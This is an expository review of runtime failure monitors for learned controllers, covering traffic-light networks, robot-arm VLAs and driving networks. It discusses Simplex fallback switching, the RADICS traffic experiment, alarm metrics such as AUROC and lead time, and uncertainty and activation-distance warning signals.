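# White-box predictive monitors for learned controllers

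## Learned controllers, unsafe trajectories and runtime monitors

A white-box predictive monitor is a program that runs alongside a learned controller and uses the controller's internal signals to try to raise an alarm before the controller causes its system to fail. The controller is usually a neural network that sets traffic lights, steers a vehicle or moves a robot arm. The alarm must come early enough for a simpler controller to take over, a person to step in, or a correction to bring the network back on course. Control engineers have paired untrusted controllers with trusted backups since at least the 1990s, but reading the untrusted controller's internal signals to get an earlier warning is a newer idea.

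### From traffic lights to robot arms

At a crossing with traffic lights, the *state* is how many cars are waiting on each approach, how fast the others are moving, and which lights are green at a given moment. An *action* is a change to the lights or a decision to hold them as they are. The *controller* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the *trajectory* is the sequence of states that follows as the lights change and the traffic responds. A fixed timer is a controller. A learned controller, also called a policy, gets its rule from training, in which a computer runs millions of simulated steps and adjusts a neural network to favour actions that keep traffic moving.

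Training favours good results in the situations that come up during training and does little to constrain the network elsewhere. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, found an example in a simulated grid of streets. They trained a network on even traffic, with 500 vehicles an hour on each road into the grid, and it beat a fixed timer by about 10%. Then they cut the flow to 100 vehicles an hour on every road but one. Although there were fewer cars, average speed under the network fell to 3.42 metres per second, compared with 5.90 under the timer. They concede that the network needed more training, but expect any trained network to have similar gaps.

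Mistakes also compound because a controller's actions affect the states it must act on next. A slightly wrong action can lead to a state slightly outside the training data, where the next action is likely to be worse. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) lists compounding errors and unfamiliar surroundings among the causes of failure in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Failures from compounding errors can be predicted only because they develop over several steps.

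Much recent work on monitors concerns robot arms run by vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T. A VLA starts as a network pretrained on images and text. Developers add a part that outputs motor commands and train the result on recorded robot demonstrations. At each step the model takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs a short chunk of future actions. The robot carries out the first few, then the model plans again. According to *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, VLAs succeed on as many as 80–90% of attempts at tasks they have seen in training and on 30–60% at unfamiliar ones.

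The usual test bed is LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated manipulation tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study robots that keep learning new skills. A typical task is to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. The simulator ends the run as a success once all the task's conditions hold (drawer open, bowl in drawer). Three suites of ten tasks each vary the layout, the objects and the goal, respectively. A fourth suite, LIBERO-Long (also known as LIBERO-10), has ten longer tasks. Many evaluations use these four suites, 40 tasks in total.

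Good VLAs now complete nearly all of these tasks when undisturbed. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, misleading instructions and delayed commands. Success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of the undisturbed rate. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the choice of disturbance. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one VLA succeeded 96.75% of the time on standard LIBERO and still 80.03% of the time across 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, with no extra training.

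### Errors, task failures and safety violations

The word "failure" covers three different events in this literature, and papers often merge them.

A controller can simply be wrong. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a self-driving car whose vision network takes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck. The car keeps a safe distance anyway, and nothing comes of the error. They measure safety on the whole system instead. For an aircraft that must taxi within 5 metres of the runway's centreline, let *c* be its actual distance from the line and define

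*y* = |*c*| − 5.

A safety violation occurs when *y* reaches zero. The network that estimates *c* from camera images may be wrong many times in one taxi run without a violation.

A robot can fail its task without endangering anything, as when an arm freezes above the table. Robots also commonly complete their tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored LIBERO runs against physical limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object being carried. Fifteen VLAs completed more than 90% of their tasks, but each broke at least one limit in 18–28% of its runs. GR00T-N1.7 had a task completion rate 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA-7B, yet a smaller share of its runs stayed within the limits (72.0% against 77.4%). These limits are proxies, some of them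 deliberately tight, and Fan and colleagues do not offer them as certification thresholds. The exact percentages would change with the limits, but a ranking by task success is a poor substitute for a ranking by safety.

Counting only violations can be misleading, because a robot that barely moves violates nothing. *SafeStage* (2026) therefore uses the share of runs that are both successful and safe as its main measure. *MANIGUARD* (2026) separates out the runs that count as safe only because the robot never engaged with the task.

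Most measurements of failure monitors from 2025 and 2026 concern task failure by robot arms in simulation, so they bear on safety only indirectly. *SAFE* is typical. Its training labels record only whether the robot finished the task, so a run in which the arm slams a bottle into the shelf and then finishes the task is labeled a success. A monitor trained on such labels helps with safety to the extent that dangerous runs also fail, and the figures from Fan and colleagues suggest that many do not.

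### Monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates. A *black-box monitor* receives only the system's state and the actions sent to it. A *white-box monitor* also reads signals from inside the controller: its hidden activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of the network), its confidence in the chosen action, or its estimate of how well the run will go.

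Black-box monitoring requires less from whoever built the controller. Sharifi and colleagues point out that firms that assemble autonomous systems often buy the network from a supplier and get neither its weights nor its training data. *ActProbe* (2026) needs neither, because it predicts failure from the action chunks the policy outputs.

"White-box" and "black-box" are better understood as the ends of a scale of access to the controller. Some monitors in between can query the controller but not read its activations, so they feed it the same observation several times and measure how much the proposed actions disagree. *SAFE* reports tests in which drawing ten action samples instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and a variant, π0-FAST, 2.21 times slower, whereas a small model reading the activations added less than a millisecond. The monitor built by Römer and colleagues samples repeated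 actions and also reads the policy's internal encoding of the camera image.

Something has to act on a monitor's alarm. In the *Simplex architecture*, a decision module does this by switching between two controllers according to the monitor's output. An untrusted controller with good performance runs the system most of the time, and a cruder but trusted controller serves as the fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a real case in which the untrusted controller was a student F-16 pilot. In May 2016 the pilot blacked out in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The onboard collision-avoidance system computed that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

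The switch must come while the fallback can still cope. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so no safety condition is broken, but no controller can now prevent the crash. The car is on an *unsafe trajectory*, a sequence of states that ends in a violation unless someone or something intervenes, and here the time for intervening has passed. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest possible braking, the car can stop in time only if

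*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

The states that satisfy this inequality make up the *recoverable set* for a fallback that brakes as hard as it can. Simplex designs guarantee safety by switching to the fallback before the system leaves that set.

Apart from any safety risk, a monitor that waits for the state to worsen lets performance drop before it intervenes. With traffic lights, average speed does not fall until queues have formed, and the fallback timer then needs time to clear them. If the decision module returns control to the learned controller as soon as speed recovers, while the unusual traffic persists, the queues build up again. In the traffic simulation of Wheatman and colleagues, a monitor of average speed with a timer as fallback raised speed during the unusual traffic from 3.42 to 4.66 metres per second. The timer alone would have given 5.90. An earlier alarm might recover part of that difference.

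### Detecting a failure and predicting one

Most monitors compute a failure score at every step and raise an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, define the *failure onset* as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. An alarm at or before the onset predicts the failure, and a later alarm only detects it. Detection comes too late to prevent the failure itself, but stopping an arm after it drops a cup may still prevent further damage. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that Sentinel, the monitor it proposes, detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

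The onset of a failure is hard to pin down because a person usually has to watch the recording and choose a moment. If a robot misses its grasp and can try again, the onset could be the first miss or the third. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) calls the choice fundamentally arbitrary in such cases and uses a measure that doesn't require it. The measure scales every run to length 1, records how far into the run the alarm came, and scores a missed failure as 1. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure began, which is the comparison that matters most for prediction. For example, an alarm six tenths of the way through a run could come before or after the robot drops a cup.

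It is easier to tell when a safety violation occurs if a measured quantity defines it. Sharifi and colleagues forecast the value of *y* a fixed number of steps ahead, and their most accurate forecaster performed best when it predicted no further ahead than the minimum time the system needs to react.

### Counting alarms over 100 runs

Suppose a robot makes 100 runs, of which 80 succeed and 20 fail. The monitor raises an alarm in 8 of the successful runs and in 15 of the failed ones. In 9 of those 15 failed runs, the first alarm comes at or before the failure onset.

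| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | successful runs with an alarm at any time: 8 of 80 | 10% |
| Detection rate | failed runs with an alarm at any time: 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Early detection rate | failed runs with the first alarm at or before the onset: 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Lead time | time from alarm to onset, for example from 9.5 to 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
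| AUROC | pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher score: 1,360 of 1,600 | 0.85 |

The detection rate makes this monitor look better than it is, because six of its fifteen correct alarms came after the mistake. Even the early detection rate is lenient, because an alarm at the moment of onset counts as early, with a lead time of zero. A fraction of a second's warning might be enough for a software switch, but not for a person in another room. Podolinsky and colleagues complain that researchers seldom test monitors systematically against true failure times.

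False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as failures become rarer. Here 15 of the 23 alarms are genuine. If the robot failed in only 5 runs out of 100 and the monitor kept the same rates, there would be about 4 genuine alarms and 9 or 10 false ones. People soon stop tolerating a monitor that is wrong this often. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the collision-avoidance system off. False alarms are more acceptable with lift doors, because reopening for nobody is a minor nuisance compared with closing on someone.

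AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *SAFE* calculates it from the highest score in each run, which discards timing. A monitor whose score jumped only after the cup hit the floor could still have an AUROC of 1. *FailureSpot* (2026) adds an AUROC over individual time steps and compares the monitor's alarm times with the average true onset. This comparison can also mislead, because a few very early alarms can pull the mean alarm time ahead of the mean onset even when most alarms come too late.

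## A fallback controller with two monitors, tested on traffic lights

RADICS (Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems) is a Simplex design with two monitors. The black-box monitor forces a switch to the fallback controller when failure is close, and the white-box monitor can trigger the switch earlier. Wheatman and colleagues presented RADICS at a workshop in June 2021 and claimed it was the first architecture to combine the two kinds of monitor. Safety depends on the black-box monitor alone. The white-box monitor is meant to reduce the performance lost before the fallback takes over and to keep the learned controller from regaining control too early.

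Johns Hopkins APL's news release *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021) describes RADICS as one of ten two-year projects that shared $6.5 million from early 2020. The researchers used traffic lights as the test bed and hoped to protect other AI-run infrastructure in the same way. In *Towards Assured Artificial Intelligence*, Smith and Wheatman had initially proposed a traffic system with only a black-box monitor, and had so far built only the two controllers.

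### Handing control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in early Simplex systems the fallback kept control forever after a switch, and that few researchers had worked on switching back. A one-way switch is safe, but after a single false alarm the system loses everything the learned controller could still have added.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots such as drones, lets the untrusted controller regain control after the fallback takes over. The fallback must keep the drone within a safe set of states and steer it into a smaller, safer set, where the untrusted controller can resume. Engineers still use two-way switching. For example, the design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control once the system is safe and stable.

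But a safe state is no evidence that the learned controller can handle whatever went wrong. If the unusual traffic persists, control can pass back and forth between the network and the timer. Wheatman and colleagues call this oscillation, and they expect it in any design that switches based only on the state of the system, unless something such as a compulsory wait limits it. If the unusual traffic outlasts the wait, control still switches back and forth, but less often. A very long wait prevents most of these switches but keeps the system on its slower controller after every brief disturbance. Choosing well when to switch back requires some knowledge of how the learned controller would perform if it took over now, which the white-box monitor is meant to provide.

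### The four regions

At each step, both controllers receive the system's state and each proposes an action. The black-box monitor calculates how far the system is from breaking an *invariant*, a condition that must always hold, such as a minimum average speed. The white-box monitor reads the learned controller's internal state and estimates how certain the controller is of its proposed action. The decision module takes the two proposals and the two monitor readings and sends one action to the lights.

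Let *m* be the margin, which is how much worse the system could get before it breaks an invariant. In the *failed region*, no margin is left. The *danger region* depends on the fallback, which needs time to correct the system. If performance can drop by a further *d* after the switch, the fallback must take over while *m* is at least *d*, and the states with less margin than this make up the danger region. The reasoning is the same as for a car's braking distance. In the *safe region*, where the margin is largest, the learned controller can act without restriction.

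RADICS adds a *questionable region* between safe and danger. Here the learned controller's confidence determines how far the system may slide before the fallback takes over. A very confident controller may keep control right up to the danger region, and an unsure one loses it sooner. Wheatman and colleagues give no formula, but a simple rule that fits their description would be to switch when

*m* ≤ *d* + (1 − *c*)(*q* − *d*),

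where *c* is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *q* is the margin at which the questionable region begins. With *d* at 1 metre per second and *q* at 2, a fully confident controller would lose control at a margin of 1, a half-confident one at 1.5, and one with no confidence at 2.

The learned controller needs more confidence to regain control than to keep it. While the fallback runs the system, the learned controller continues to propose actions, so the monitor can still measure its confidence. Once the system has recovered enough to re-enter the questionable region, the learned controller regains control only if it is very confident.

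This arrangement limits the harm a bad white-box monitor can do. If it overrates the controller, the black-box monitor still forces the switch to the fallback at the edge of the danger region, and the system loses only its early warning. If it underrates the controller, the fallback runs more often than necessary. Both errors reduce performance but not safety, as long as the designers have drawn the danger region correctly. Wheatman and colleagues say the white-box monitor could not keep the system safe alone, because it may misjudge the situation or the situation may change too fast.

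### What the design requires

One of RADICS's two preconditions is that no single decision may lead to total failure, because otherwise the fallback would have to stay in control all the time. In terms of the margin, one action must never take the system from outside the danger region straight to failure. Wheatman and colleagues think this probably excludes self-driving cars. Robot arms are harder to classify. An arm can drift away from its target over several seconds, which leaves time for an alarm, but it can drop a glass in a single action.

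The other precondition is an acceptable fallback. If engineers can prove that the fallback is safe in every state, the guarantee extends to the whole system. Without such a proof, Wheatman and colleagues would use whatever algorithm does the job today, arguing that people already accept its risks and that RADICS would fail no more often than that algorithm does.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because an algorithm's record comes from situations that arose under its own control, while in RADICS it must take over situations that a different controller created. For example, a timer that has run a junction for years may never have had to clear the queues caused by a learned controller's mistakes.

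The fallback can also perform poorly in some conditions. Smith and Wheatman tested a timer that stayed green long enough to empty the road, so that a car would wait at most once in each direction it travelled. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, some cars no longer got through on one green. Switching from their learned controller to the timer in traffic that heavy would have raised the average wait from 3.14 time steps to 23.2.

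### The traffic test

Wheatman and colleagues tested RADICS in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a program that simulates individual vehicles. The streets formed a two-by-two grid of crossings, and cars entered on its eight outside edges. The fallback was again a timer, whose cycle made each car wait at most once at a crossing. The learned controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Training took 80 million steps, or about a week, with 500 vehicles an hour on each outside edge.

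The test ran for 25,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or just under 42 minutes. It began with nearly 17 minutes of the training traffic. During the five-minute anomaly that followed, inflow dropped to 100 vehicles an hour on seven of the eight edges, and the total fell from 4,000 to 1,200. The training traffic then returned for the last 20 minutes.

The black-box monitor measured the average speed of all the cars. Every ten seconds, the white-box monitor took the inflow of the past ten seconds, simulated the next 100 seconds assuming that this inflow would continue, and reported the resulting average speed. The timer took over if either the measured or the predicted speed fell below 4 metres per second. The network got control back only when both speeds were above 5 metres per second and at least 60 seconds had passed since the timer took over.

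Wheatman and colleagues compared four set-ups and reported these average speeds, in metres per second:

| Set-up | Whole run | Before the anomaly | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.65 | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| Network alone | 5.53 | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| Network and timer, black-box monitor only | 5.76 | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| Network and timer, both monitors (RADICS) | 5.94 | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

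The network alone was 11% faster than the timer in ordinary traffic, but it did worse over the whole run because of five bad minutes and their aftermath.

During the anomaly, the gap between the network and the timer was 2.48 metres per second. The black-box monitor alone recovered 1.24 of that, or 50%, and the two monitors together recovered 1.64, or 66%. According to Wheatman and colleagues, the two monitors did better because RADICS switched to the timer much earlier and stayed with it, as the test simulations kept predicting trouble. With only the black-box monitor, the system oscillated between the two controllers.

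Weighted by duration, about 73% of the white-box monitor's benefit came after the traffic had returned to normal. The monitor added 0.40 metres per second during the anomaly and only 0.27 afterwards, but the period afterwards was four times as long. The network alone recovered slowly from the anomaly, averaging 5.47 metres per second in the same traffic in which it had averaged 6.23. RADICS probably began the last 20 minutes with shorter queues to clear.

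The monitors can also be compared by how long each set-up needs to make up for one anomaly. In ordinary traffic, vehicles move 0.62 metres per second faster under the network than under the timer. After the anomaly and the 20 minutes that followed, the network alone would need another 25 minutes of undisturbed traffic to catch up with the timer. With the black-box monitor it would need about 10. RADICS overtook the timer within the 20 minutes. On these figures, a city with such an anomaly every hour would gain from either version with a monitor, while a city with one every half-hour would gain only from RADICS.

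### Where the lost speed went

Wheatman and colleagues wanted a system that beats the timer in ordinary traffic and roughly matches it in the anomaly. RADICS managed the first but was 14% slower than the timer during the anomaly. The threshold of 4 metres per second explains some of the loss in the version without a white-box monitor, since speed had to fall by more than a third from its usual 6.23 before that version responded. It explains less of the loss in RADICS, whose test simulations should have picked up the change quickly. Within 20 seconds of the anomaly's start, the monitor had a full ten-second sample of the new traffic. Even if every car had stood still for those 20 seconds and then moved at the timer's usual speed, the average would have been about 5.5, compared with the 5.06 that RADICS averaged.

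Either the alarm took longer than 20 seconds, or the timer needed a long time to clear the congestion left by the network. Both are plausible. A road that carries 500 vehicles an hour gets one or two cars in ten seconds, and a road that carries 100 usually gets none, so the monitor was estimating traffic flow from only a few cars. A longer sample would have made the estimate steadier but delayed the alarm.

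False alarms do not seem to have been a problem. None of the about 100 test simulations that the monitor ran before the anomaly triggered a switch, since all three set-ups with the network behaved identically in that period. However, this evidence covers only 17 minutes of traffic, of exactly the kind the network had trained on.

### A white-box monitor that read nothing inside

The white-box monitor in this test ran the controller forward in a simulation, which requires a working copy of the network but no view of its internals. It read no activations, confidence or value estimate, so it was not really a white-box monitor. Wheatman and colleagues do not state outright that the simulation used the network rather than the timer, but it must have, because the timer averages 5.90 in the anomalous traffic. A simulation of the timer would therefore have predicted speeds above 5, and the monitor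 would have handed control back.

So the test left out the central part of the design. It didn't measure the network's confidence or use a sliding scale in a questionable region. The same threshold of 4 metres per second applied to both measured and predicted speed. Wheatman and colleagues leave the internal signals to future work. They suggest measuring how similar the current situation is to those in training and how far the current state is from one in which the controller would decide differently, ideally with several such measures combined in one monitor. Whether any of them would have given a useful warning here is an open question. A network can be confident in a bad action in a situation that its training never covered, and this network's training hadn't covered a grid with seven quiet roads.

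The simulated forecast also had advantages it would lack on real streets. SUMO probably ran both the forecasts and the traffic. If so, the monitor had a nearly perfect model of the roads and drivers, and only the future inflow was uncertain. Other monitors that simulate ahead also depend on the accuracy of their models. A monitor that simulates 100 seconds of traffic every ten seconds must also run at least ten times faster than real time, which is easy for four crossings but much harder for a city.

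The evaluation also lacks a simpler comparison. The anomaly was a change in how many cars entered the grid, which a sensor on each road could have counted. A black-box monitor that raised an alarm when the inflow no longer resembled the training traffic might have done as well as the test simulations, without a copy of the network. A speed monitor with a threshold of 5 instead of 4 might have too, but Wheatman and colleagues report no other thresholds. The results are evidence that an earlier alarm recovers more performance, but not that raising one requires access to the controller's internals.

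### One run, and no sequel

Wheatman and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They describe a single simulation with a single anomaly, which they chose because they already knew the network handled it badly. The cars took random routes, but they report no spread over repeated runs. The difference between 5.64 and 5.63 after the anomaly therefore means nothing, and the 0.40 metres per second that the white-box monitor added during the anomaly comes from one five-minute stretch.

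A better-trained network might have coped with the anomaly and left the monitors little to recover, but some evidence suggests that more training of the same kind would not have helped. Smith and Wheatman compared an earlier traffic network after 50,000 and after 1,000,000 iterations of training at 500 vehicles an hour. The extra training cut the average wait at that volume from 13.7 time steps to 0.96, but at 100 vehicles an hour the wait went from 11.1 to 11.3. The network still beat the timer at the lower volume, where the timer averaged 13.6, so sparse traffic alone did not make this network worse than its fallback. The anomaly in the RADICS test was lopsided as well as sparse.

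The planned next steps were a larger and more complicated grid, better white-box monitors, and a version in which each traffic light has its own RADICS and the lights switch individually or together. No such study appears in JHU DSN's *Publications*, the paper list of Amir's laboratory, whose entries for 2022 to 2024 are about power grids that must withstand cyberattacks and natural disasters. Learned controllers are also absent from JHU DSN's *Research*, a summary of the laboratory's current topics. The closest candidate for a follow-up is *Runtime Assurance for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* by Dementyeva, Hickert and colleagues (2022), a conference paper with Sookoor among its authors, but at two pages it has little room to report a larger test. No one appears to have published results from running RADICS with a monitor that reads the network's internal signals.

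## Warning signals that need no examples of failure

A monitor can use several signals inside a learned controller without any record of the controller failing. Engineers log the signal during normal operation, set a threshold that it seldom crosses, and treat a later crossing as a warning. Römer and colleagues argue that this approach suits robots because causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because no set of recorded failures would cover all the ways a robot can fail. The drawback is that such a monitor detects departures from normal operation, many of which are harmless.

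### Confidence in the chosen action

A controller that picks from a short list of actions, such as the phases of a traffic light, usually computes a score *z* for each action. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The *top-two margin* is the highest probability minus the second highest. The *entropy* takes in the whole list:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

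Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The warning is a high entropy or a small margin between the two most likely actions. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the margin is 0.85 and the entropy is 0.57 bits. With 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, the margin drops to 0.01, almost what it would be if all three actions were equally likely. But the entropy is only 1.24 bits out of a possible 1.58, because the third action is still unlikely.

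Both measures can raise false alarms. If two queues at a crossing are equally long, either phase is a good choice, and the margin is close to zero even though nothing is wrong. False confidence is more dangerous. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give the first action a probability of 0.58, while scores of 4, 2 and 2 give it 0.79, so an odd input that merely scales up the scores can make the network look more confident. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reject softmax probabilities and entropy as unreliable for networks as complex as those that steer cars. Many controllers also don't output probabilities. A steering network may output a single angle, and many recent VLAs generate continuous actions without explicit probabilities.

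### The controller's own value estimate

Reinforcement learning often trains a second output alongside the action, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from the current state:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …].

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A low or falling value is the warning. The value provides information that confidence doesn't, because a controller can be quite sure which action is best even when every action leads to a traffic jam.

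A monitor can also compare each estimate with what happens next, using the temporal-difference error

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *s*′ is the next state. Suppose the estimate is 50, the next reward is 1, the next estimate is 40 and *γ* is 0.99. Then *δ* is −9.4, and the run has just taken a turn for the worse by the controller's own estimate.

Training corrects *V* only in the states it visits. Elsewhere the network extrapolates from states that look similar. Training also uses *r* + *γV*(*s*′) as the target for *V*(*s*), so a mistake about one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Methods that choose the action with the highest estimated value also bias the estimates upwards. If ten actions are all worth 50 and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the highest estimate will average about 58. The overestimate can persist in rare states because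 training visits them too seldom to expose it.

A value estimate could have been misleading in the RADICS test, where traffic was lopsided. If fewer cars had usually meant higher speeds in training, the network's estimate could have risen as seven of the eight roads emptied, just as performance collapsed. Wheatman and colleagues did not report the network's value estimate. Controllers that learn purely by imitation, as most VLAs do, don't have one.

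### Disagreement, and two reasons for it

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data settle the right action, the networks should agree. Where data are thin, each fills the gap in its own way. With *N* networks *f*₁ to *f*_N and average output *f̄*, the usual score is the variance of their outputs:

*u*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ (*f*ₙ(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*))².

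*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and here it stays on during operation, so repeated passes over the same image give slightly different outputs. A third method draws several actions from an unmodified network, which is possible with policies that generate actions from random noise.

These methods do not all measure the same thing. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a standard formula that splits the variance of an action *a* into two parts:

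Var(*a*) = E_θ[Var(*a* | *θ*)] + Var_θ[E(*a* | *θ*)].

*θ* denotes the network's weights, which vary over all settings that are plausible given the training data. The first part is *aleatoric* uncertainty, the variation that remains when the weights are fixed, for instance because there are several good actions. The second is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and appears as disagreement between plausible networks.

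Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1). If every network in an ensemble goes left half the time and right half the time, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is 1 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the networks always go left and the others always go right, the total variance is still 1, but all of it is epistemic. Repeated samples from a single network would give a false alarm in the first case and no warning in the second, where they would all be identical.

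Disagreement within an ensemble can also miss failures. Networks trained on the same data can share its gaps, and if they all learn the same wrong shortcut, they will agree on the wrong action.

### Distance from familiar activations

Another approach ignores the action and asks whether the network's hidden activations resemble those from normal operation. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest stored example,

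*d*(*h*) = minᵢ ‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖,

where *h* is the current list of activations and the *h*ᵢ are stored ones. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data. But the monitor must search the store at every step, and activations that happen to vary over a wide range dominate the distance, whether or not they matter.

The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for how much the activations normally vary, and for how they vary together:

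*D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average of the normal activations and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose there are only two activations, averaging 5 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and with a covariance of 0.8, so that they tend to rise and fall together. If *a* and *b* are their deviations from average, the formula becomes

*D*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 1.6*ab*) / 0.36.

The points (7, 5) and (7, 1) are both 2.83 from the average in a straight line. The point (7, 5) fits the usual pattern, with both activations 2 above average, and has *D*² = 4.44 and *D* = 2.1. The point (7, 1) breaks the pattern, with one activation 2 above average and the other 2 below, and has *D*² = 40 and *D* = 6.3. If normal activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 11% of them have a *D* at least as large as that of (7, 5), and about two in a billion have one at least as large as that of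 (7, 1).

The formula works for data that form a single cloud around their average. If normal activations form two clouds, say one for reaching left and one for reaching right, the average falls in the empty space between them, and a strange activation there would get a distance near zero. Real networks also have hundreds or thousands of activation values per layer, and estimating their covariance takes many more examples than there are values.

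*Random network distillation* avoids describing the cloud at all. Engineers create a network *g* with random weights and freeze it, then train a second network *f* to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. The score is the remaining error,

*s*(*h*) = ‖*f*(*h*) − *g*(*h*)‖.

The second network was trained only on familiar inputs, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. This signal is unreliable if the network is too weak, because it then makes large errors on all inputs, or if it generalises so well that its errors stay small even on new ones.

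All distance scores computed from hidden activations depend on what the network represents. If the network discards the detail that makes a scene dangerous, the activations will look ordinary.

### Driving simulators, 2019 to 2024

Three linked studies tested such signals in Udacity's driving simulator, where a network uses camera images to steer a car round a track at up to 30 miles an hour. The main network, Nvidia's DAVE-2, was trained for these tests to imitate a human driving in sunny weather. The studies count crashing or leaving the road as a failure.

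SelfOracle, the monitor of Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, reads nothing inside the controller. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, trained on images of normal driving. The score is the average squared error per pixel, so a high score means an image unlike those in training. They tried it on 72 simulated drives in sunshine, darkness, rain, snow and fog. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the best version caught 77% of failures and raised alarms in 4.6% of the windows of normal driving. (Their introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which does not match their results.)

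Each window lasted about three seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute. A stricter threshold cut this to about one every 25 minutes but caught only 56% of failures. The tests left more than four seconds between the window and the failure, and accuracy held up fairly well even at six seconds. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues advise caution about the six-second result, because the simulated weather worsened smoothly and the images looked strange long before the car was in trouble.

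A monitor that sees only images has little to go on when the weather is fine and the network itself is at fault. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, therefore looked at which parts of the image the network was responding to. They computed an attention map, the derivative of the steering angle with respect to each pixel,

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*,

and averaged it over 20 noisy copies of the image. One of their best scores was the average change in the map from one frame to the next, on the theory that attention which jumps about is a sign of poor confidence. Besides bad weather, they tested 20 deliberately faulty networks driving in sunshine. Three seconds ahead, this score caught 98% of failures, but only 44% of its alarms were correct.

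*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) then tested ensembles and dropout against both earlier monitors on 265 failures. The table gives averages over extreme weather, moderate weather and faulty networks. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Precision, average over 1–3 s | Failures caught 1 s ahead | Failures caught 3 s ahead |
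|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 100% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 100% | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 98% | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 94% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 93% | 82% |

The ensembles did best, but they raised a few false alarms, contrary to the abstract's claim of "without any false alarms". An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of fifty took 17.7, while ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than an ensemble. SelfOracle caught 95% of failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those caused by faulty networks, of which the ensemble of five caught 92%.

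I would not put much weight on the exact ranking.

ThirdEye clearly outperformed SelfOracle in its own evaluation but did worse than SelfOracle in the evaluation by Grewal and colleagues, who changed the time windows and gave each monitor its best threshold. They chose those thresholds using the same failures on which they report results, which inflates every result in the table.

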